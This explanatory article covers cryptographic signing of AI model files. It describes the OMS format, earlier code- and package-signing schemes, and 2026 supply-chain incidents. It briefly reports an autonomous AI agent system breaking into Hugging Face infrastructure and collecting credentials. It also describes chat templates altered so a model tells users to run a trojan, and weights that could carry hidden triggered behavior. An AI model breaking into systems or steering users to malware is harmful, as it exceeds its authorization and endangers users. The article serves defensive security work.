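# Cryptographic signing of AI model weights and their accompanying files

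## What does it mean to sign a model?

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to a machine-learning model's files, so that anyone who receives them can check who signed them and whether they have changed since. The method comes from code signing, which software makers have used for decades on programs and updates. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software, published a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

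Signing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to copy and run. Unlike people who use a model through a company's website, those who download one handle its files themselves. These files total many gigabytes and usually come from a site the developer does not run, often from an account that is not the developer's.

### The files and the people who handle them

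Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a compact example. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files*, a page from a language-model toolkit, lists fifteen files:

| Files | Combined size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Four weight files ("shards") | 15.0 GB | Hold the learned numbers |
| Shard index | 23.4 KB | Maps each block of weights to its shard |
| Three configuration files | about 1 KB | Describe the architecture and the default settings for producing text |
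| Four tokenizer files | about 11 MB | Convert text into the numbers that the model processes, and back |
| License, use policy, README | about 52 KB | Legal terms and documentation |

The weights account for more than 99.9 percent of the bytes, but the small files that come with them can do just as much damage. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face, the best-known hub for sharing models. Its config.json directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files. If a user allowed the model to run its own code, loading it started a credential stealer before the software had read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

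Another small component, the chat template, sets how a conversation is laid out before it reaches the model. The same month, a security researcher named Düzgün reported finding five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total, among the 3.27 million public ones he had examined on Hugging Face. In the campaign he studied most closely, attackers had appended a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights, in a part that the software for running models does not read. They then altered the chat template so that every answer opened with a command to extract and start the program. The model otherwise worked normally, and as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out, chatting with it infected only users who ran the command. Five repositories in three million is a tiny share, though such a scan counts only the tricks it is designed to detect.

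Several parties handle these files between training and use. Google's April 2025 post announcing the first stable version of the model-signing software describes three stages, in which one team trains a large model, a second fine-tunes it for a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams often belong to different companies and pass the model along through hubs. Quantizers add a further step by rewriting the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, and uploading the result as new files.

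Many people can contribute to a single model repository. The Hugging Face page *gpt-oss-120b*, for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, shows six contributors and a chat template that was updated after the first upload. An earlier snapshot on Hugging Face credits one of the site's employees with helping to remove another template file. Red Hat, a software company, keeps a separate copy on Hugging Face with its own edits to the README. These changes are ordinary maintenance, but they mean that a user who asks for "OpenAI's model" may get one of several sets of files, and that OpenAI did not necessarily make the last change to any of them.

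### Digests, keys and certificates

A digest, or hash, is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one. People can therefore check whether two copies of a model match by comparing their digests, instead of putting both copies on one machine and comparing them byte by byte.

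A key pair is two values that a program generates together, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. If the signer and checker shared one secret key instead, anyone who could check a signature could also forge one.

To sign a file, the signer's program computes the digest and combines it with the private key. In symbols, for a file *m*, a digest function *H* and a key pair (*sk*, *pk*), the signer publishes

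*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)).

To check a file *m′*, a recipient runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*), which succeeds only if *m′* has the same digest as the signed file *m* and the signature *s* was made with the private key that matches *pk*. Chainguard, a company that sells secured software components, demonstrates both steps on a text file with two commands from OpenSSL, a standard cryptography toolkit. Without the signature, a digest published beside a file would protect very little, because whoever replaced the file could also replace the digest with a new one.

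A public key doesn't include its owner's name, so an impostor can generate a key pair and claim it is OpenAI's. A certificate is a short document, signed by a third party, that links a public key to a name. Without certificates, a recipient could confirm that the same key had signed two releases but would need other evidence of whose key it was.

The third party is a certificate authority, an organization that checks an applicant's claim to a name before it signs the certificate. Without certificate authorities, recipients would have to get every publisher's key through a route they already trusted, such as a meeting in person. Even with them, recipients must decide in advance which authority, key or identity to accept. Engineers call this starting point the trust anchor.

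Since a model consists of many files, the signer first writes a manifest listing each file and its digest, then signs the manifest. Changing a listed file means its digest no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest invalidates the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS works this way. OMS accepts plain keys, certificates from an authority, or Sigstore, a service that lets people sign with an existing login.

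### What a signature adds to the checks already in place

Most downloads already have some protection. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Andrew Nesbitt (2026) says that people questioned his recommendation to sign software packages four or five times in a month. They asked what a signature adds when the connection to the registry (the equivalent of a hub for packages) is already encrypted and the project already records each package's hash. He concedes that on an ordinary day, the only visible effects of signing are a little extra computing time and a few lines of configuration.

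Browsers mark an encrypted connection with a padlock. The hub presents a certificate for its web address, and the encryption prevents anyone on the network from altering the data. This protects the data only between the hub's server and the user's computer, so if the server holds the wrong file, the user will still receive it.

A pinned digest also guards against later changes, because the user records a file's digest once and then refuses any file that doesn't match it. On Hugging Face, the usual method is to pin a commit, the identifier of one saved state of the repository. The hub's download tool fetches the latest commit on the main branch by default, but Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* documents a "revision" option that requests a particular commit. Pinning a commit also fixes the large files, because the repository's Git history stores a small pointer file in place of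 each one. OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading* reproduces such a pointer, which contains little more than the SHA-256 digest and size of the real file.

Nesbitt's argument is about where the pinned value came from. A pinned hash shows that the bytes have not changed since the user pinned them. It does not show that they were the right bytes or who produced them, and it cannot help with a first download, when the user has no earlier value to compare against. For example, two uploads on Hippius, a smaller hub, both carry the README of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model. The uploads, *teutonic/qwen3.6-35b-a3b-genesis* and *teutonic/albedo-qwen3.6-35b-genesis*, each contain 40 files totaling 67.0 GB, but their digests differ. The difference may well be innocent, but a user could pin either one and pass every later check without learning which, if either, matches the Qwen team's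 release.

A signature adds the missing link to a person or organization. A recipient who already knows the Qwen team's public key could test both uploads against it, on the first download, without trusting the hub. The test establishes that the holder of a certain key vouched for these files, which is somewhat less than establishing that they are "the right bytes", and Nesbitt's fuller case relies on further signed records of how each file was produced. Some practitioners think that a signature alone achieves little. Chainguard's *How to make package signing useful* agrees that plain signing helps mainly when an attacker has taken over the whole registry, and then only if users have a trustworthy record of who owns which package. Chainguard has a commercial interest in more elaborate schemes, but users do need such a record, because a signature from an unknown key is about as useful as no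 signature.

### Three attacks

Model signing is meant to stop three kinds of attack, and the three checks do very differently against them.

| Attack | Encrypted connection | Pinned digest | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file in the hub's storage or on a mirror | Misses it | Notices, if the user pinned before the swap | Notices, even on a first download |
| Someone takes over the publisher's hub account | Misses it | Protects the pinned version, but not a user who moves to the "new release" | Notices, unless the attacker can also sign |
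| Someone uploads files under a false claim of authorship | Misses it | Misses it | Notices, if the user insists on a particular signer |

Nesbitt's example of a swapped file comes from Codecov, which makes a software testing tool. An attacker modified one of its scripts in a storage bucket after the company's build system had produced it. Hugging Face had reason to worry about the same thing in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure and collected cloud and cluster credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Someone who had pinned a model's digest before the break-in could check that this model hadn't changed. A new user had to rely on the company's statement. A publisher's signature, made with a key kept outside the hub, would have given that user an independent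 check. But an old release keeps its valid signature, so a dishonest mirror operator could still serve an outdated version unless the user also checks which version is current.

In March 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to add a malicious component to axios, a legitimate software package, Google's threat analysts reported. Signing protects against this kind of attack only if access to the uploading account does not also give the power to sign. Hugging Face lets contributors sign individual commits because Git, the version-control system underneath the hub, controls who may upload a change but does not verify the author's name on it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* notes that anybody can label a commit as the work of Elon Musk. Contributors who sign their commits and add their public key to their account get a "Verified" badge. But they add that key on the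 account's own settings page, so an intruder who controls the account could presumably add another.

Attackers published two rounds of malicious releases from Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software. In the first round, they compromised the company's build process, so the genuine workflow produced the bad package and the signed record that normally accompanied a release was valid. The record helped investigators work out where to look, but it did not stop the release. In the second round, the attackers used an old access token that nobody had revoked to upload packages without signed records, and Nesbitt counts the absence of those records as a warning.

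An attacker can fake a model's authorship without breaking into anything. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word and told users to run a script named loader.py, which downloaded a password stealer on Windows machines. The malicious code was in a function named "_verify_checksum_integrity", which switched off the security check on its own encrypted connections and then fetched the attacker's command. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) judges that figure almost certainly inflated. A secure connection didn't protect users, because the malware was hosted on Hugging Face itself, and pinning a digest would only have ensured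 that they got the same malicious files each time. A signature check would have rejected the copy, provided that OpenAI signed the original and the user's software required OpenAI's signature. Software that accepts unsigned models or any signer would have let it through.

### How models differ from ordinary packages

Software packages face the same three attacks, and registries have worked on countering them for years. Models add difficulties of their own, beginning with size. Computing a digest requires reading every byte, which is quick for a package of a few megabytes but noticeably slow for the 196 GB of gpt-oss-120b. A single shard in that release takes up 10.5 GB (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b*).

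A package is also usually distributed as one archive with one digest, while a model is a directory of files. The listing for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 26 files, eleven of which hold weights in seven formats for different software. Two people can therefore both run "GPT-2" and have no weight file in common. The signature has to cover the whole set, and criminals have already exploited schemes that cover less. *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (Help Net Security, October 2026) described archives that contained a genuine program, with a valid signature from OpenAI or Anthropic, next to a malicious library file that the signature did not cover and that the program loaded at startup. A model directory with signed weights and an unsigned chat template would have the same weakness.

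The last difference is that nobody can review weights by reading them. Recipients of source code can look at what changed between two versions. Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights", in which an attacker could make a slight alteration or plant a behavior that appears only on specific inputs. Scanners can find a program hidden at the end of a file or a strange instruction in a template, because those are code and text, but a malicious edit to the weights looks like any of the billions of other numbers. The recipient of a model therefore depends more on knowing where it came from than the recipient of source code does, so OpenSSF recommends signing the model during training and checking the signature on upload to a hub, on selection for deployment, and before anyone uses the model as the starting point for another.

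## What did earlier code and package signing achieve?

Software makers were signing programs long before anyone signed a model, with widely varying results. Signing became routine on Windows and Linux and remains so. Two large package registries offered it for years and then withdrew it, largely because almost nobody used it. The cryptography was similar in each case, and the main difference was whether the installation software checked signatures automatically.

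### Windows programs and Linux archives

Microsoft introduced its code-signing system, Authenticode, in 1996. A software company buys a certificate from a commercial certificate authority and signs its programs with the matching private key. Windows comes with a list of accepted authorities, so users never have to look for a publisher's key. When a user opens a downloaded program, Windows checks the signature and shows either the publisher's name or a warning that the publisher is unknown, which the user can click past. Windows is stricter with drivers, which run in the core of the operating system. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions have blocked unsigned drivers by default.

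Linux distributions check signatures on whole collections of software. Debian, for example, keeps tens of thousands of packages in an archive and signs one index file for each release. That file contains the digests of longer lists, which contain the digest of every package. The public keys come with the operating system, and Debian's package manager, apt, has checked the index by default since the mid-2000s, so even users who have never heard of digital signatures benefit from them from the first update.

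Debian's signature comes from Debian itself, not from the people who wrote the programs. Volunteer packagers fetch each program from its author, and a Debian tool called uscan can check the author's own signature at that point. In *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, a mailing-list discussion, one packager liked this feature but found it hard to trace an authoritative key for other people's projects, though it was trivial for his own. The automatic check of Debian's own signature works well because one organization runs the archive, holds the signing keys and supplies the installer. It still had weaknesses, and Nesbitt traces The Update Framework, a later design that divides signing among several keys, to research on how Linux updaters failed in the late 2000s.

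### Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Two famous attacks got past signature checks that worked as intended. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers signed the Windows drivers it needed to install with private keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. The signatures were valid, so Windows loaded the drivers. After the discovery, the certificate authority VeriSign revoked both companies' certificates. How the attackers got the keys has never become public.

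The SolarWinds attackers got malicious code signed without needing to steal a key. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 the attackers planted malware on the company's build server. When the server compiled Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its own certificate, as it did with every release, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Revoking the certificate could not fix the problem, because the build server would have kept producing malicious code that SolarWinds would then sign with its new key.

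Nesbitt suggests that publishers could guard against the second case by having two independent parties build the same source code and releasing the program only if the outputs match. An attacker would then have to compromise both build systems in the same way. A stronger signature on a single server's output would not have helped.

### Optional signing on PyPI and Docker Hub

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software, for years let authors upload signatures made with PGP. PGP is an encryption system from the 1990s in which people generate and publish their own keys. The standard installer, pip, never checked these signatures. To check one, a user had to find the author's key, decide whether it was the right one, and run a separate program.

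In May 2023, PyPI's administrators found that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 PGP signatures in three years. Around 30 percent of the keys were missing from the major public key servers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Only 36 percent of the keys could be used for a meaningful check (Stufft, 2023, *Removing PGP from PyPI*). Even if those keys had made every signature, they would have covered only 0.3 percent of the files uploaded in the period. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures that month.

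PyPI was partly responsible for the low use of signatures. In a forum thread, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant replied that administrators had signaled for years that they might drop the feature, which gave projects little reason to adopt it. OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, published its signatures on a separate site instead. Linux packagers know where to find them and use them to check that nobody has tampered with the copies on PyPI. The same kind of signature was useful to a small group of professionals who had a reason to check it and knew whose key to expect.

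Docker Hub, a registry for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), had better tools. Its signing system, Docker Content Trust, arrived in 2015 and managed keys for publishers. But downloads didn't contact the signature service unless users turned on checking in a setting. Ten years later, Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads from Docker Hub used the system.

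In August 2025, the oldest certificates for Docker's official images began to expire. Docker's software did not refresh certificates it had already stored, so downloads began to fail for the few users who had turned on signature checking. Docker advised them to turn it off. Docker decided to close the signing system because few people used it, its software no longer had maintainers, and newer signing tools had replaced it. Docker (2026) set the final shutdown for December 8, 2026, and Microsoft plans to remove the same system from its Azure registry in March 2028.

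Checking signatures by default seems to matter because it exposes mistakes. If apt rejects a package list, thousands of users notice the same day and Debian has to fix it. A PyPI author's expired key, by contrast, probably went unnoticed until someone tried to check the signature, and that person learned that failures were normal. Publishers also have little reason to sign if they know users won't check.

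### The four-registry study

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what makes people sign. It compares PyPI, Docker Hub, Hugging Face and Maven Central (the main Java registry). The researchers could not assign developers to registries at random, so they used existing differences between the registries, a design called a quasi-experiment. Maven Central had required signatures since 2005, PyPI had discouraged them, Docker Hub had a dedicated signing tool, and Hugging Face had no stated policy.

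The researchers kept packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. They examined about 206,000 packages on PyPI, 92,000 on Docker Hub and 128,000 on Hugging Face, along with a random sample of 50,000 on Maven Central. For each registry they measured how many items had a signature and how many of those signatures passed a check. The figures for 2023 were:

| Registry | Policy | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
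|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% of files | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% of image versions | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, then removed in May | 0.2% of files | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None stated | 0.1% of commits | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, contributors had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (individual changes to a repository), and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers relied on the website's "Verified" label and could not find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them. The same model can contain both signed and unsigned commits, so even a valid commit signature may cover only part of what a user downloads.

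Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP, yet their signing rates differed by a factor of several hundred. The difficulty of PGP therefore can't explain the gap by itself, and Schorlemmer and colleagues attribute it mainly to Maven's signing requirement. That requirement was already ten years old when their data began, so they could not compare Maven before and after it. Their conclusion assumes that developers on the registries otherwise behave alike. They concede that Hugging Face may be an exception, since many of its users are researchers with little incentive to follow secure engineering practices.

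Two later policy changes allowed before-and-after tests. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the signing rate fell over the following six months. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about each image, and signing rose there but not significantly elsewhere. The tests were imperfect, because Docker Hub's rate also shifted slightly around the time of PyPI's change, and PyPI's change is very unlikely to have caused that shift.

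Docker Hub's dedicated signing tool didn't persuade many people to sign, but it apparently prevented them from signing badly. Its perfect score is partly a result of how signatures were measured, because the tool would not upload a bad signature and the researchers could only check whether a signature existed. On Maven Central and PyPI, problems with public keys caused more than 99 percent of the failures. The researchers counted a signature as invalid if its key had since expired, even if the key was valid at the time of signing, which somewhat overstates the problem. But among Maven files whose keys had expired by the time of the study, 16.8 percent had signatures made after the expiry date.

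Signing rates did not change significantly after the SolarWinds attack, or after a 2019 breach of Docker Hub that forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts. Past signing was a much better predictor. On Docker Hub, the chance that an image version was signed rose from 2.5 percent to 88 percent if an earlier version of the same image had been signed. On Hugging Face, it rose from 0.07 percent to 15 percent. Schorlemmer and colleagues read this as a sign that getting started is the main hurdle. It could also mean that people who sign once tend to be people who sign regularly, and the two explanations cannot be told apart from these data.

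### Why people don't sign or check

Researchers have documented since 1999 that tools like PGP are hard to use. People struggle with the interfaces and often misunderstand what public and private keys are for. Two of the studies that Schorlemmer and colleagues review found no significant difference in usability between manual and automated encryption tools, though another found that users preferred the automated ones.

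Sigstore lets people sign with an existing login, so they don't have to look after a long-lived key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about what encouraged or discouraged their use of it. The study found that these factors depended partly on where an organization deployed the tool, and that practitioners' choice of signing tool changed over time. Because it covered only 17 people, all experts, the study can show what kinds of problems arise but not how common they are among ordinary developers.

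Organizations that sign all their final products may still check few signatures. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), every organization signed its final products, and ten participants from nine organizations called signing a very strong guarantee of where software comes from. Yet only three participants, from two organizations, reported checking signatures from their own colleagues, and none checked those of outside contributors. The study recommends better education and more attention to incentives. Incentives seem more promising, since the participants evidently already understood the value of signing.

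### Attestations on npm and PyPI

PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript, have since moved to attestations built on Sigstore. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, and on these registries it usually records which source repository and automated workflow produced a package. The workflow signs with its own temporary identity, so the author doesn't have a signing key that could be lost.

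On PyPI, attestations grew out of Trusted Publishing, which lets an automated workflow upload a package without a stored password. More than 19,000 projects had registered for it by November 2024, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024). PyPI then built signing into that process, so projects that publish from GitHub's automation service with the standard upload tool get attestations by default (PyPI, 2024). Only 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them at launch, according to the announcement thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, but 17 percent of all uploads in 2025 included one (PyPI, 2025). PGP never came near that figure on PyPI, although the two measures count slightly different things.

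Attackers kept publishing malicious packages all the same. The major cases of 2026 differ in whether the malware came with a valid attestation:

| Incident | How the attacker published | Valid attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| axios (npm, March) | Stolen maintainer account | No |
| LiteLLM and telnyx (PyPI, March) | Stolen upload token | Not established |
| TanStack (npm, May) | Hijacked release workflow | Yes |
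| Red Hat cloud console (npm, June) | Stolen GitHub account, then the release workflow | Yes |

The axios attacker spent about two weeks deceiving the package's lead maintainer by posing as a company founder, using a convincing Slack workspace and a video meeting. During the meeting the maintainer installed what he took for a missing update, which gave the attacker control of his computer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's account, in which the attacker also used the stolen credentials to delete users' warnings. The malicious versions stayed on npm for about three hours.

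Signing could have helped here. Datadog Security Labs (2026) found that the previous genuine release came from an automated workflow, while the attacker uploaded directly from the account. The malicious versions therefore had no attestation. But VentureBeat (2026) reported that npm still accepted an old access token alongside the newer method, and that nothing rejected an unattested release from a project that normally attested its releases. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes one way to catch such a release on PyPI. A project's lock file, which lists the exact packages it uses, can also record their attestation data, so that a direct upload stands out.

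In the PyPI cases, attackers used an exposed upload token to publish password-stealing versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and telnyx, a communications package (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026). According to Akamai (2026), telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. Its users therefore probably had no earlier attestations and would not have found a missing one suspicious.

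The TanStack attack was more worrying, because every signature was genuine. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) sets out how they did it:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the privileges of the real project.
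2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files. They read the workflow's temporary identity token from the machine's memory, then used it to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a user who required that exact source would still have accepted the malware. The only visible anomaly was that both workflow runs had failed, and standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

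SLSA is a framework that grades how well build systems protect their records. Security firms reported that the malicious packages met its Build Level 3, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called this a first for npm malware. SLSA disputes the grade. Level 3 requires a build system to keep builds from tampering with each other's caches and to keep signing credentials out of their reach, and npm's standard attestations meet only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its top grade, but the attack did break both requirements. A system that met them would have blocked this route, but it would not have prevented the workflow misconfiguration that let the attacker in.

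About three weeks later, attackers compromised 32 packages that Red Hat uses for its cloud console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) explains that they had taken over an employee's GitHub account through a malicious code editor extension. They then added their own code to the company's repositories without review and triggered the release workflows. Unit 42, a security research group, found that the packages had valid attestations, which were accurate because Red Hat's systems had built them. These attacks followed the SolarWinds pattern. Sigstore had removed the kind of long-lived key that Stuxnet's makers stole, so the attackers targeted the process that was allowed to sign.

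### What the precedents predict for models

If hubs allow signing but don't require it, probably few publishers will sign, and a major attack on a hub is unlikely to change that for long. The very low rate on Hugging Face is a weaker guide to future signing than the other rates, because it measures signatures on individual commits. These protect users less than a signature on the whole model would, so publishers had less reason to add them.

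Judging by Maven's experience, a hub that required signatures would probably get them quickly, but many would fail a later check unless the hub's upload tool created and tested them. None of the four registries combined a requirement with a dedicated signing tool, but Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that doing both would make signatures common and valid. A hub could also have its usual upload tool sign by default without requiring it, as PyPI does with attestations. That worked for packages because many authors already published through automated workflows. Model publishers who upload weights by hand or straight from a training cluster would need a different default.

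Getting users to check signatures will be harder. Debian's installer can check everything because it uses the same few keys each time. A program that loads models from a hub has to match each signature to one of thousands of publishers. It could start by rejecting unsigned releases only from publishers who have signed before. That rule would have stopped the axios release but not TanStack's.

If model signing becomes common, attackers will have more reason to break into the systems that publish models, and some malicious models will have valid signatures. Nesbitt's remedy for SolarWinds would be hard to apply to these models. Two parties can often compile the same program and compare the results, but training a large model twice would be extremely expensive, and small differences in hardware and timing usually produce different weights.

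## How does the OpenSSF format sign a directory of model files?

OMS produces one small signature file for a whole model directory. The file, named model.sig by default, contains a signed list of the model's files and their digests. The publisher uploads it next to the model's files, which signing does not change.

### From a Sigstore project to a common format

The OpenSSF signature format, OMS, grew out of a Python library called model-signing. Work began in August 2023 with Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), a public code repository. An OpenSSF working group led by staff from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the library's first stable version in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, presented it as a tool for models of any format and size. In June 2025 the group published the format separately so that other programs could read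 and write the same signature files without the library.

In version 1.0, when a check failed, the command-line tool reported the failure, then also reported that the check had passed and exited with the code for success. A person might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated pipeline normally looks only at the exit code, so it would have accepted a tampered model. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the fix under version 1.0.1. The same update restored support for experimental signatures from before version 1.0, because some were already in production systems. The developers had to reproduce the old version's bugs to keep those signatures valid.

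Version 1.1.0 added support for keys held in hardware devices, another hash function, clearer error messages and several options for choosing which files to check. It also broke signing with the default settings. Version 1.1.1 fixed this on October 10, 2025, and was still the latest release in May 2026. The package's listing labels it "alpha", meaning early test software, although Sigstore has promised a stable programming interface since version 1.0.

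At least two other versions of the library exist. *Model Transparency Go*, by the developer sampras343, is a rewrite in Go, the language of most Sigstore tools, and its developer has offered it to the project. The other, securesign's *Model Transparency*, is a modified copy of the Python library that can sign models stored in container registries.

### Building the list of files

Suppose a publisher has a directory called my-model that contains a configuration file (config.json), a tokenizer (tokenizer.json), and weights (model.safetensors, named after a common format for storing weights). The publisher runs "model_signing sign my-model" and logs in if signing through Sigstore, and the library does everything else.

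The library first computes a SHA-256 digest of each file in the directory and lists it with the file's path relative to that directory. Because the list contains only relative paths and digests, moving or renaming the directory doesn't affect the signature, and neither does changing the files' dates or permissions.

By default, the list has one entry per file. A publisher can instead have the library cut large files into 1 GB slices and hash several slices at once, which saves time but makes the list longer. The 10.5 GB weight file in gpt-oss-120b would become eleven entries. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* offers the hash functions BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives to SHA-256.

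Next, the library sorts the entries by path. Different operating systems list the files in a directory in different orders, and files hashed in parallel finish at unpredictable times. Sorting ensures that the same model always produces the same list.

For the example, an abridged version of what the publisher signs looks like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "my-model", "digest": { "sha256": "5e1b..." } }
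  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256" },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a41c..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "07d9..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",    "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "c3f2..." }
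    ]
  }
}
```

The manifest is the list under "resources". The "serialization" entry records how the publisher computed the digests, so that the recipient's software can use the same settings. The digest under "subject" stands for the model as a whole. To get it, the library joins the file digests in order and hashes the result:

*D* = *H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *d*₃), where *dᵢ* = *H*(*fileᵢ*).

*D* is a short name for a set of files, but it depends only on their contents and order. Renaming config.json to config_old.json would not change the order, so *D* would stay the same. The library catches renamed files by comparing the full lists.

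The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) confusingly describes the file list as part of the "subject". That description apparently predates version 0.3.0, which changed the layout. A tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, describes the newer layout shown above.

### The statement, the envelope and the bundle

OMS puts the list of digests inside three layers, all taken from existing software-signing standards, although a signed list alone would be enough to detect tampering.

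The innermost layer is the structure shown above, called an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for signed records about software, and the attestations on npm and PyPI use it too. Every in-toto statement lists its subject, then the type of record (the "predicate type"), then the record itself (the "predicate"). This lets a program without model-specific code recognize the record as a model signature and pass it to software that can read it. OMS loses part of this benefit by using *D* as the subject's digest. A general-purpose tool could find a statement about config.json if the file's own digest were the subject, but it can't match *D* to anything unless it implements OMS's method for computing the digest.

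The second layer is a DSSE envelope (for "Dead Simple Signing Envelope"), which holds the statement, a label for its type and one or more signatures. The envelope solves a problem with signing JSON, the text format of the statement. Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing, which means the same and yet has a different digest. DSSE avoids this by storing the exact bytes that the publisher signed. For a type label *t* and a statement *p*, the signer computes

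*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*("DSSEv1" ‖ len(*t*) ‖ *t* ‖ len(*p*) ‖ *p*)),

with a space between the parts. Including the type label means that nobody can take a signature from one kind of document and present it as a signature on another. Including the lengths removes any doubt about where the label ends and the statement begins. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives a more practical reason for the envelope, which is that publishers can distribute one file instead of a separate manifest and signature.

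The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what the recipient's software needs to check the signature. If the publisher signed through Sigstore, the bundle contains a short-lived certificate and evidence that a public log recorded the signing. If the publisher used an ordinary certificate, it contains the chain of certificates leading up to the authority. If the publisher used a plain key, it contains information that identifies the public key. OMS uses a Sigstore bundle even when the publisher never contacts Sigstore, so that one program can open any OMS signature. An impostor can also create a well-formed bundle, so the recipient still has to know which key or identity to expect.

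Red Hat compares this design with two older approaches, one of which is to sign each file separately. Each signature is then valid on its own, so someone could combine the configuration from one release with the weights from another without causing an error. OMS prevents this because one signature covers the whole set of files.

The other approach is to pack everything into a single archive and sign that. With OMS, publishers can instead keep distributing models as loose files, which hubs and loading software expect, and after a small edit they need to upload only the changed file and a new signature. Red Hat's objections to archives are not very convincing. It objects that any small change would require a new signature, but editing config.json invalidates an OMS signature too. It also objects that checking a signature would mean loading the whole model into memory, but ordinary hashing software,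 including the model-signing library, reads a large file in small pieces.

### Checking a downloaded copy

Signing works without any configuration, but to check a signature, the recipient has to supply a public key, a trusted certificate or, for Sigstore, the signer's identity and login provider. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, there is no sensible default for these.

The library then works through these steps:

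1. It checks the signature on the envelope against the key or identity that the recipient supplied. If this fails, it stops.
2. It reads the manifest and the hash settings from the signed statement.
3. It hashes the files in the recipient's copy with the same settings.
4. It compares the two lists. Every path and every digest has to match.

This order saves time because step 1 takes a moment, while step 3 can take minutes for a large model. The library rejects a forged list before reading any weights. If an attacker changes model.safetensors and edits its digest in model.sig, the signature no longer matches the statement, and verification fails at step 1. It also fails there if the attacker signs the edited list with a new key, because the recipient checks the signature against the publisher's key.

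If the signature is valid, the outcome depends on the comparison of the two lists. The last column shows what happens if the recipient turns on "ignore_unsigned_files", an option that came with version 1.1.0:

| Change to the example model | What the comparison finds | Default result | Ignoring unsigned files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of model.safetensors changes | Same path, different digest | Fails | Fails |
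| Someone renames tokenizer.json to tokenizer_old.json | One listed file missing, one unlisted file present | Fails | Fails |
| Someone deletes config.json | One listed file missing | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds chat_template.jinja | One unlisted file present | Fails | Passes |

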